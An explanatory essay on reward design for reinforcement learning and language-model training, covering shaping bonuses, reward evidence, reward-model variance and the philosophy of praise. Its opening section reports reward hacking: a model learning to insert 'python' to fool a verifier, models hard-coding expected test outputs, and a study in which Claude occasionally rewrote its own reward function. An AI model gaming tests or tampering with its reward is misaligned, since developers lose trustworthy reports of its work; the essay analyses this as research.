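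Rewards can do damage even when a model doesn't want them. GRPO reinforces whatever scores well, so the model that learned to write "python" need not have wanted reward. Turner draws a similar distinction in reply to people who think reward hacking by language models has refuted him. "Reward hacking" covers both attempts to raise the reward for its own sake, such as rewriting the code that computes it, and unintended solutions that happen to score well, such as hard-coding the outputs that a test expects. He argues that nearly all the cases observed so far are unintended solutions. He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic tried to lead its Claude model step by step toward altering its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

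Turner is right that hard-coding test outputs doesn't show that a model seeks reward. The Anthropic result also supports him, but only on tampering. He acknowledges that researchers have no reliable way to test whether a model chose an ordinary answer because it expected a reward. His reply concerns only the model's motives. A developer whose model fakes its test results has the same problem whatever those motives are, and the cause is a reward that scored cheating as success.

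### Why a cause of learning may still have to be accurate

Turner's practical conclusion does not follow from his account of the mechanism. Even if a reward is only a cause of learning, no learner ever wants it, and it has no meaning in the update rule, it might still have to track quality to cause the right learning. A furnace switches on when it receives a current from a thermostat. It does not represent temperature or aim to keep the house at 20°C, but the house stays at 20°C only if the current depends on the temperature in the right way.

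Chris van Merwijk, who had earlier co-written a paper on the goals that training can produce, made a related objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that someone can call reward an objective while accepting that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations, and that denying it is an objective adds nothing to the account of how the system works.

The dog example shows that a trainer who chooses rewards for the behaviour they build must still judge each attempt accurately and raise the requirement as the dog improves. A treat for slightly raised paws rewards a poor attempt, so it violates the absolute version of the quality standard. But the trainer gives it because raised paws are closer to standing than paws on the floor, and the dog can't yet do better. This satisfies the ordinal version, since the better attempt earns more than the worse one. A trainer who gave treats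 for lying down would be following the same update rule and would get a dog that lies down. If the trainer kept giving the same treat for slightly raised paws after the dog could manage more, the dog would have little reason to stand.

A better example for Turner is the simulation by Shang and colleagues, in which a false reward of −1 for a mediocre answer helped even though it violated the ordinal version too. But choosing such a reward requires knowing in advance which fairly good answer is keeping the model from learning a better one.

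In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner mainly argues against robust grading, a much stricter demand than either of these. Robust grading requires an objective so accurate that a very capable agent could safely maximise it. He considers an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person would expect a plan to produce. This agent doesn't care about the diamonds themselves, and it will look for plans that fool the person. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader can be fooled by some inputs. He would rather build an agent that cares about diamonds, and he thinks an imperfect training signal could produce one.

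This is a good argument that a training reward does not have to withstand every attempt to game it. Errors in the reward can still do harm, though, because a model can learn to exploit them without looking for them, as in the "python" experiment.

Turner also accepts that the best way to improve some system might be to make its training signal represent people's goals more accurately, but he argues that this would be a discovery about a particular learner and training method, and would not follow from what a reward is. His argument establishes that point, and so removes one reason for the quality standard, the belief that a reward is by nature a statement of how good something is. It does not address another reason for the standard, which is that training amplifies whatever scores well.

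### Reward as evidence of a hidden value

One can agree with Turner that the reward is not the goal and still hold that a reward can be right or wrong about something. Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, took this position in a May 2026 talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*. He asks what in human and animal minds corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, had considered the related question of whether a person's values are the expected values of actions or the intrinsic rewards of outcomes.

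De Font-Reaulx argues that a reward is supposed to do two jobs that are hard to combine. It has to guide learning from the start, so it must be simple enough for inborn signals to supply, and it also has to be what the agent ultimately tries to obtain. The pleasure of sweet food can guide learning, but if such signals were also our ultimate aim, science and love would only be means of getting more of them, and the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Goals such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish are more plausible as ultimate aims, but people acquire them by learning, so they can't guide learning from the start.

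De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind estimates and tries to obtain this quantity rather than the signals themselves. He compares this to depth perception. Light from an object produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to estimate the distance to the object, not the state of the retina. Similarly, food produces a reward signal, which the mind uses to update its estimate of the food's value. A reward signal from a drug or a button is like an optical illusion, which a person can discount after learning what causes it.

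Wentworth and Lorell had made a similar proposal in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). In their example, a person enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, then feels disgusted on hearing that they are ant larvae. The person later realises that eating any insect would produce this disgust, whether or not it conflicted with their values. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about those values, and the person partly restores their earlier opinion of the dish. Learning that escamoles are healthy can also improve that opinion, without any new reward signal.

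It is less clear what the hidden value is. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to a fictional character, whom people can learn about and hold beliefs about even though the character doesn't exist. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by what it does, which is to drive motivation in proportion to its size. In his example, a psychologist could fully explain the behaviour of a man who pursues holiness even if nothing in the world were holy. He treats whether anything makes estimates of value true as a separate question.

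When a developer trains a machine, the developer's wishes are a more definite candidate for the hidden value. Mathematicians can also study learners that have to estimate that value. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a learner that never perceives its reward directly and can only estimate it through experiments, which may have downsides. The paper proves a limit on how much the learner loses as a result.

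### Signals that are right on average

To show how evidence of this kind could teach a learner, de Font-Reaulx uses temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from situation s onward. When it receives reward r and moves to a new situation s′, it calculates the error in its earlier estimate and corrects part of it:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + α · δ

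The step size α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error to correct. De Font-Reaulx omits α from the rule, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. In his example, a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese worth 1. If both estimates start at 0, δ is 1, and the estimate for the sound rises. Once it reaches 1, the cheese no longer produces an error. Schultz, Dayan and Montague found in 1997 that the activity of dopamine cells in the brain resembles δ.

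In the usual theory, r drives the update and is also what V predicts. De Font-Reaulx replaces it with an observation o that may be a noisy sign of basic value u. The estimates still converge on the true values if

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

which means that for each situation, action and result, the signal is right on average. The proof he relies on also assumes that the learner stores a separate estimate for every situation. In the standard theory, the learner must in addition keep revisiting each situation and gradually reduce its step size.

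Suppose an action has a true value of 0.5 and nothing follows it, so V(s′) is 0. Each signal is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every signal is wrong by 0.5, but the signals are right on average. The table shows the estimate, which starts at 0, over five signals. In the last column, α is 1 for the first signal, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, so the estimate is the average of the signals so far.

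| Signal | Estimate with α = 1 | Estimate with α = 0.1 | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

With α at 1, the estimate copies the latest signal and never settles. With α at 0.1, it rises slowly toward 0.5 and then keeps fluctuating around it, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The running average converges, with a standard deviation of 0.05 after 100 signals and 0.005 after 10,000.

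These signals don't even rank actions reliably. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and earns a signal of 1 half the time, while another is worth 0.6 and earns a signal of 1 60% of the time. The worse action then gets the higher signal in 20% of single comparisons (0.5 × 0.4), the better one gets it in 30%, and the rest are ties. The learner will still find the better action, given enough signals.

A learner will not find the better action if its signal is wrong in a consistent direction. De Font-Reaulx's example is a learner whose basic value is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar. To use invented numbers, suppose that an apple is worth 0.8 and gives a signal of 0.5, while a doughnut is worth 0.2 and gives a signal of 0.9. The estimates converge on 0.5 and 0.9, so the learner comes to prefer doughnuts. At that point δ averages zero, nothing in the signals indicates a mistake, and more experience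 only makes the wrong estimates more stable.

A person can correct such an error with information from elsewhere. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. Temporal-difference learning alone cannot make this kind of correction, and neither can GRPO, which uses a score in the same way whatever produced it. De Font-Reaulx also claims that a rational agent of the kind he describes would not press a button to produce its own reward signals, since that would be manufacturing misleading evidence. This holds only if the agent knows what causes its signals. A simple temporal-difference learner that got a signal of 1 from pressing the button would raise its estimate of the value of pressing it.

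De Font-Reaulx's condition does better than the weakest version of the quality standard, which requires only that the signal be right on average over the model's outputs. The "python" verifier met that requirement at first, but it fails de Font-Reaulx's condition from the start because the condition applies separately to each kind of output, including wrong answers that contain "python".

The condition is sufficient for learning but often stricter than necessary. A verifier that errs at random violates it, yet the policy can still improve as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones on average. Lv and colleagues violated it far more seriously by giving Qwen-2.5-7B reversed rewards, and the model still learned. However, a learner with a separate estimate for each question would have learned to answer every question with reversed rewards wrongly.

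Evidentialism is a middle position between the two standards. As in the quality standard, a signal can be right or wrong about something beyond itself, and consistent errors are faults. But no single signal has to match what it indicates, which is also true in the effect standard, because signals matter for the estimates they eventually produce.

It does not explain why a biased signal sometimes helps, as the false −1 did. The dog's treat is easier to explain, because it can be accurate evidence that the dog is getting closer to performing the trick, even though it is misleading as evidence that the dog has performed it. Temporal-difference learning already separates the immediate reward r from V(s′), the value of the position that an action leads to, and the formal theory of shaping rewards depends on this distinction.

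## Rewards designed for what they teach

The dog's treat for raised paws is a shaping reward. Such rewards are useful when a learner would almost never reach the goal by chance, but the learner may get more reward by collecting them than by reaching the goal. Designers can restrict the form of the extra reward so that this can't happen, or they can try many rewards and keep the one whose trained learner does best.

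### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. A beginner steering at random will hardly ever reach the goal, so a reward for arriving would teach it very little. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding toward the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

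Circling was worthwhile because the program earned points for approaching the goal and lost none for moving away. Suppose it earns one point for each metre it gains on the goal. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it comes 60 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of the lap and moves 60 metres farther away during the other, so every lap earns 60 points. Seventeen laps earn 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 for riding straight to the goal, and the program can keep circling.

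This reward ranked each movement correctly, because moving a metre toward the goal always earned more than moving a metre away. It therefore met the ordinal version of the quality standard for single steps and failed only when the rewards were added up over many steps. Human trainers who give rewards generously can cause the same kind of loop.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules out such loops. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for places closer to the goal. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

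F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are best with or without this bonus.

The proof is easiest to see by adding up the bonuses along a route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …
= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Over T steps, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term approaches zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the task ends in a situation with a potential of zero. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started.

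The difference shows in a small loop where a learner travels from A to B to C. From C, it can either return to A or leave for the goal, which is worth 10 and ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9. One designer adds a flat bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal. Another uses potentials of 0, 3 and 6 for A, B and C, and 0 for the goal.

| Step | True reward | With flat bonus | With potential bonus |
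|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| C to goal | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| **Discounted total from A, leaving at C** | 8.1 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| **Discounted total from A, circling forever** | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the best policy never reaches the goal. With the potential bonus, returning to A cancels everything the learner gained on the way to C, so a lap earns 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. If the potential of A were 2 instead of 0, both totals in the last column would fall by 2, and leaving would still earn 8.1 more.

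The bonus changes every policy's total by the same amount, so it preserves the order of all policies, not only which one is best. It therefore passes Skalse and colleagues' test for unhackable rewards, which almost every inaccurate reward fails. Yet its rewards for individual steps are badly wrong as measurements. The step from C to the goal is worth 10 but earns 4, while the step from A to B achieves nothing in itself but earns 2.7.

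The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds that the potential form is necessary as well as sufficient. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may make an inferior policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

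The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. A designer who assigns high potentials to dead ends will slow the learner down, though the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, which proves that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials added to its estimates of each action's value. The bonuses therefore work as a first guess about which situations are promising, and experience can correct a bad guess.

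The ideal guess for each situation is the highest total reward obtainable from it. In the loop, these values are 8.1, 9 and 10 for A, B and C. With them as potentials, every correct move earns 0 and going back to A earns −2.71, so a learner that looks only one step ahead makes the right choice. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, but designers can often estimate them roughly. For a grid in which each step earns −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8.

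Potential-based bonuses can't help a method such as GRPO when it gives a whole answer a single weight. If each step earned a bonus and later steps were not discounted, the bonuses would add up to the same total for every answer to the question, and subtracting the group mean would remove that total. They can help only where training credits steps separately. The half marks that Shang and colleagues gave for obeying one of two instructions, however, remain in an answer's final score, so they could change which answers the model came to favour.

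### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) gave the designer far more freedom. In their optimal reward problem, which Bratman and colleagues later restated, the designer has a measure of success, called fitness, and looks for the reward that trains the learner with the highest average fitness over a range of environments.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal in a walled grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty, and after drinking it had a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty again at each step. They tried 3,240 rewards, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

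The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive amounts for not being hungry. Thirst therefore lowered a hungry animal's reward by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the animal seldom ate. The total penalty depends on how long the animal stays thirsty, so it isn't a potential-based bonus, and no theorem guarantees that it won't distort behaviour. Singh and colleagues found a good value by trying many.

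Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with the quality standard. The animal had to find a closed box, open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the animal did then could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 rewards still favoured opening boxes, giving a hungry animal −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 in most other situations. When food appeared, the animal was already opening boxes, and it ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. An animal with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn to get food from the boxes.

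These animals learned by Q-learning, which eventually finds the best policy for any reward, given enough experience of every situation. With unlimited time, the fitness measure itself would have been a good enough reward. A different reward helped because the animals' lives were short. It made drinking and opening boxes immediately rewarding, so the animals didn't have to work out which of many earlier steps had led to a meal.

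### Learners that cannot see far enough

Sorg and colleagues tested the role of such limits more directly by varying how far ahead a learner could plan. A simulated bird lived in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The designer measured success by the number of worms eaten. Finding the best route could require planning up to eight steps ahead. A bird that could plan only three steps ahead saw no difference between its options when the worm was farther away, so it moved at random.

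The researchers added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current position. The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the bird last took that action there, so an action repeated after two steps earned 0.5 and one repeated after ten earned 0.9. Such actions have no value to someone who wants worms eaten, but the bonus made the bird search the corridors systematically until it came close enough to plan the rest of the route.

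The bonus made no difference to a bird that did no planning and so ignored rewards, or to one that planned eight or more steps ahead and so already behaved optimally. Between these extremes, it helped greatly. In some cases, a bird with the best bonus did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's own reward.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far as it liked but could not see the worm until reaching it. The differences were much larger.

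| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Designer's own reward | 0.009 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| Also remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird with the perfectly accurate reward ate about 700 times less often than one that moved at random. It planned with a model that could not represent where the worm was, and the reward for eating did nothing to correct its plans. The best reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. With that reward, the bird did about 65% as well as one with an adequate memory, although its model was no better than before.

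These are toy problems, and Sorg and colleagues designed the corridors to show the effect. The results still support the general prediction that the case for departing from the designer's measure should weaken as learners improve. The bicycle task fits this prediction. About twenty years after the original experiments, newer algorithms trained a single agent to balance and reach the goal without any shaping.

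### Learning the bonus during training

Trying thousands of rewards is feasible for a grid of 36 squares but not for a large neural network. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced the search with a method that adjusts the reward gradually over the learner's lifetime. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) applied the idea to the policy-gradient methods that now train language models in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. They call the designer's reward the extrinsic reward and the learned bonus the intrinsic reward.

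Let θ be the policy's parameters and η the parameters of the network that produces the bonus. Training alternates between two updates:

θ′ = θ + α · ∇θ J_both(θ, η)

η′ = η + β · ∇η J_ext(θ′)

Here J_both is the expected sum of extrinsic reward and bonus, J_ext is the expected extrinsic reward alone, and α and β are step sizes. The first line trains the policy as usual. In the second line, J_ext doesn't mention η, but the new parameters θ′ depend on it because the bonus affected the update that produced them. The chain rule therefore gives

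∇η J_ext(θ′) = (∂θ′/∂η)ᵀ · ∇θ′ J_ext(θ′)

The first factor is how a slightly different bonus would have changed the policy's update, and the second is how that change would affect the extrinsic reward. If increasing the bonus for some action by 0.1 would have produced an updated policy that earns 0.02 more extrinsic reward, the derivative is 0.2, and the method raises that bonus regardless of how good the action was when the learner took it.

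This turns the effect standard into a training rule, but the derivative covers only a single update, so a bonus that would help only after many updates gets no direct credit. The method also inherits any flaw in the extrinsic reward. If that reward came from the verifier that accepted any answer containing "python", the bonus would come to reward whatever helped the model learn to write "python".

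### Reward models as teachers

Razin and colleagues argue that a reward model needs enough reward variance as well as accuracy to be a good teacher. For a given question, reward variance is the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's average score, with answers weighted by their probability under the policy. Variance depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas accuracy depends only on their order.

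Suppose two reward models score three answers whose true worth is 0, 0.5 and 1. The first model gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.0 and 1.0. The first orders all three pairs correctly, while the second gets one wrong because it scores the worthless answer above the mediocre one. If the policy is equally likely to give each answer, the variance of the reward is about 0.00007 under the first model and 0.20 under the second.

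For a very simple policy that stores one adjustable number for each answer, the exact gradient changes that number in proportion to

(probability of the answer) × (its score − the average score)

Under the accurate model these changes are tiny. The rate at which average true worth initially rises is proportional to a sum over the three answers. Each answer contributes the difference between its score and the average score, multiplied by the difference between its true worth and the average true worth. The sum is 0.01 for the accurate model and 0.45 for the less accurate one, so the policy initially improves 45 times faster under the less accurate model.

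Razin and colleagues prove a more general version for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer, and the actual time can increase by more. The bound holds for any measure of reward, including true quality, because a policy that barely changes can't improve much by any measure. The hard part of the proof is showing that a gradient that starts small doesn't grow quickly.

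They also prove that for any starting policy of the simple kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves it arbitrarily slowly and an almost entirely inaccurate one that improves it fast. The inaccurate model gives one excellent answer a high score and all the others low scores in the wrong order. With 10,000 possible answers, it correctly orders only the pairs that include the excellent one, or 0.02% of all pairs. Training is fast only if the policy already gives the excellent answer fairly often, because the time needed is inversely proportional to that answer's starting probability.

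For this reason, the best reward model to train with also depends on the policy. Suppose answers P and Q are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to P and another only to Q. A policy that sometimes gives P but almost never gives Q will get usefully different scores from the first model and nearly identical scores from the second. The second model is better for a policy that sometimes gives Q but almost never gives P.

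Low accuracy has another drawback besides the greater risk of reward hacking. Razin and colleagues found that at the same level of true quality, a perfectly accurate reward model typically left the policy closer to where it started, so training had changed less of its other behaviour. When developers use a reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, a perfectly accurate one is always optimal, even if its scores are close together.

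### What the experiments found

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models of varying accuracy and added a perfectly accurate one with low variance. They used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy for one epoch. A reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score the policy was trained on, and 0.83 with the rise in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with true quality, though the researchers warn that the negative sign is partly due to including the accurate model with low variance.

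The experiment used only six reward models, and the correlation between variance and true quality was weaker, between 0.26 and 0.41, in four other versions with a 1-billion-parameter policy. A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted true quality better than variance alone in all five versions, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.94. Variance mainly predicts how quickly a policy learns what the reward model favours, and the reward model must still be accurate for that learning to improve true quality.

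They then compared four public reward models. The table shows how much true quality rose after training. The headings give each reward model's score on RewardBench, a public accuracy test. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Language model and method | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
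|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RLOO | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.131 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 0.279 | 0.274 | 0.290 | 0.281 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.159 |

With RLOO, the best teacher was different for each language model, although for Pythia the top two were too close to separate. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three language models, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and never produced the largest gain in true quality. Variance doesn't explain everything in the table. Pythia's best teacher, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, had the lowest variance of the four, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did worse despite having more variance and the same accuracy on Pythia's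 answers.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, which solves the problem of small gaps in the example with three answers. If a group contains each answer once, the advantages are as follows.

| True worth | Accurate model's score | Advantage | Less accurate model's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.22 | 0.1 | −0.59 |
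| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 0.52 | +1.22 | 1.0 | +1.41 |

The sums change from 0.01 and 0.45 to 1.22 and 1.00, so the accurate model is now the slightly better teacher. When a group has only two answers, the division turns any gap between their scores into +1 and −1, so only the order of the scores affects the update.

This limits how far the main experiment applies to GRPO. Razin and colleagues made their accurate but slow reward model by shrinking the true reward a thousandfold on half of the questions. They then rescaled each reward model once across all questions, which could not restore the gaps between answers on that half. GRPO would restore them because it rescales each question separately. The same applies in part to the true reward. Its variance among answers to the same question was only 0.256, on a scale where the variance across all answers to all questions was about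 1. Most of its variation was therefore between questions, which does not help a policy choose between answers to the same one. They ran GRPO only with the four public reward models. The differences between those models' results then mostly fell within the variation between runs for Llama-3.2-1B but remained large for Pythia.

The division has no effect when all the scores in a group are identical. If a reward model gives a high score only to an answer that the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight will include that answer less than 0.1% of the time. In nearly all the remaining groups, every advantage is zero, so the theorem about learners with different habits still matters for GRPO.

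It enlarges errors as well as real differences. Suppose each score in the example has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first model would then rank the worthless answer above the mediocre one about 36% of the time, and GRPO would give these mistakes as much weight as large, certain differences. The second model's much larger gap between the best answer and the others would hardly ever reverse. Razin and colleagues raise a similar concern about multiplying all rewards by a constant, which amplifies the noise from sampling only a few answers, though in preliminary tests it did not change their results.

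### The measure behind the design

All of these designs give some behaviour more or less reward than it is worth, but the researchers still judge each design by a measure of quality. Ng and colleagues use the original reward, Singh and colleagues use fitness over an agent's lifetime, and Zheng and colleagues use the extrinsic reward after an update. Razin and colleagues use scores from ArmoRM, their stand-in for human preference.

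Separating this measure from the training reward lets a designer use a measure that is too slow or infrequent to train with. The number of meals an animal eats over 75,000 steps, for example, is a sensible measure of its success but a poor guide to its next move. The disadvantage is that the designer has to train a learner to check what a reward teaches. For potential bonuses, the theorem guarantees without any training that the best policy stays the same, but the designer must still train a learner to find out whether the bonuses save any time.

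Conclusions about which reward models train a policy well can also depend on how quality is measured. In one version of their experiment, Razin and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with another reward model, both to label the training data and to judge the results. With the same 1-billion-parameter policy, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers and the rise in quality increased from 0.03 to 0.77.

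## Praise as judgement and praise as encouragement

The designer of a reward can measure success in one way and give the learner a different signal, much as teachers record an honest mark but say something kinder to the pupil. Philosophers disagree about whether the kinder remark counts as praise. Some think praising people means judging that they have done well, so undeserved praise is a mistake, as an undeserved reward is under the quality standard. Others see praise as a way of getting people to do better and think its results justify it, as under the effect standard.

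Suppose a pupil hands in the second draft of her first history essay. The first draft only listed events. The second argues that a famine caused a revolt but gives no evidence. Her teacher would give the first draft 2 out of 10 and the second 4, where 5 is a pass. The teacher could say "this is good", "this is better than your last" or "keep going".

### Belief, feeling and address

*Praise* (Telech, 2022) surveys the main theories of what praise is. It covers praise for morally good actions, but most of its distinctions also apply to schoolwork. On the simplest theory, to praise someone is just to believe that they deserve credit. Michael Zimmerman compares this to judging that there is a credit in the person's "ledger of life". The belief can stay private, and it is correct only if the person deserves credit. On this theory, a teacher who says an essay is good without believing it has only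 pretended to praise it.

Telech objects that believing someone acted well is not enough for praise. He imagines a woman who spends hours helping a man with his asylum application. Satan could judge that she did the right thing for the right reasons and still think her a sucker, which would hardly be praise. Many philosophers therefore identify praise with a favourable emotion, such as gratitude or approbation. Stout (2020), in *On the Significance of Praise*, doubts that praise requires such an emotion. Stout once congratulated a student on having over 17,000 Instagram followers without feeling any admiration, and a beaten boxer can grudgingly praise a hated rival.

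In Telech's own theory, praise is a form of address in which the praiser invites the other person to take credit for an action by joining in valuing what it meant to the praiser. An invitation puts some pressure on people to accept but does not require it. Holroyd (2024), in *Proleptic praise*, reports Cheshire Calhoun's objection that there is little point in telling people they have acted well, because they usually know it already. Telech replies that they could not have valued the action jointly with the praiser until the praiser spoke. Learners are an easier case for him, because they often can't tell whether their work has improved. A teacher who says "this is better than your last" invites the pupil to take credit for having made an argument. "Keep going" offers her no credit, so on this theory it isn't praise.

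Telech adds that praise should rest on good evidence as well as on merit. A teacher who praises an essay without reading it does something wrong even if the essay is excellent.

### Praise as a means to better conduct

Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, have often treated praise as a tool. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a utilitarian deciding which qualities to praise should mainly consider the usefulness of the praise rather than that of the quality. Self-love may be useful to society, but people already have plenty of it, so there is no point in encouraging more.

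J. J. C. Smart took a similar view in *Free Will, Praise and Blame* (1961). According to Telech, Smart held that praising a kind of action means encouraging people to act that way. Smart later wrote that a utilitarian may have to hide approval when showing it would do harm, and may even have to praise actions he does not approve of. On this theory, "this is good" would be the right thing to say about the failing essay if it led to a better third draft than either of the other remarks would. The theory can also count against praising someone who deserves it, and Stout gives the example of a person who would become overconfident and stop trying to improve.

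Telech objects that Smart separates praise from what the praiser thinks, which makes praise hard to distinguish from a reward. Smart's claim also doesn't imply that all encouragement is praise, since a promise of sweets might encourage the pupil just as well.

Some evidence suggests that positive responses help learners. Telech cites studies in which specific praise, unlike a reward alone, increased people's motivation to pursue an activity for its own sake. Holroyd cites a chapter by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach reporting that beginners pay more attention and learn more after positive feedback than after negative feedback. This evidence favours all three of the teacher's remarks over "this is weak", but it doesn't show that positive feedback helps when the pupil hasn't earned it. Holroyd also notes that some kinds of praise lower motivation.

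### Praise that entrenches values

Holroyd approaches praise through cases in which people reject it. A stranger on the subway told Matt Lindauer, a white man, that he was the "best daddy ever" because he was carrying his baby in a carrier. No stranger has said anything like it to his co-author Serene Khader, a brown woman. Lindauer can agree that it is good for fathers to look after their babies, but he and Khader object to the praise's underlying assumption that people should expect very little of fathers.

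Holroyd argues that when people praise, they signal which values they are committed to. They also take certain expectations for granted, and unless someone objects, the conversation continues as if everyone shared them. Objecting is difficult because it seems rude to criticise a person who was trying to be nice, and because the praiser can always deny having assumed anything. The praise therefore pressures everyone who hears it to accept those values and expectations.

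She calls such praise proleptic, meaning that it treats certain values as already present in people's conduct and thereby helps to establish them. She distinguishes this from reinforcement or reward after the act. She does not explicitly compare it with encouragement, but her account implies several differences. Encouragement is meant to improve the later conduct of the person addressed, and it fails if that person ignores it. Proleptic praise can help establish values among bystanders even when the person praised rejects it, and the praiser need not intend this effect. It also has to celebrate something, whereas a teacher can say "keep going" without celebrating anything. The values it entrenches may be harmful, as the subway example shows.

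If the teacher says "this is good" in front of the class, the other pupils may conclude that an argument without evidence is good enough, even if the pupil herself doesn't believe the remark. If they know the teacher would have failed the same essay from anyone else, they may instead conclude that the teacher expects little of her. Praising her for making an argument would affirm something the teacher wants from everyone.

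Some philosophers reserve praise for people with well-developed moral or practical abilities. Holroyd requires only that a person can respond to social pressure to endorse values, so beginners qualify.

### The three remarks compared

| Remark | Is it true? | Does it give deserved credit? | Likely use to the pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is good" | No, the essay would fail | No | May keep her writing, but gives her no reason to add evidence |
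| "This is better than your last" | Yes, 4 against 2 | Yes, for making an argument | Confirms that the change was an improvement |
| "Keep going" | Neither true nor false | No, it gives none | May keep her writing, but she has to guess what to change |

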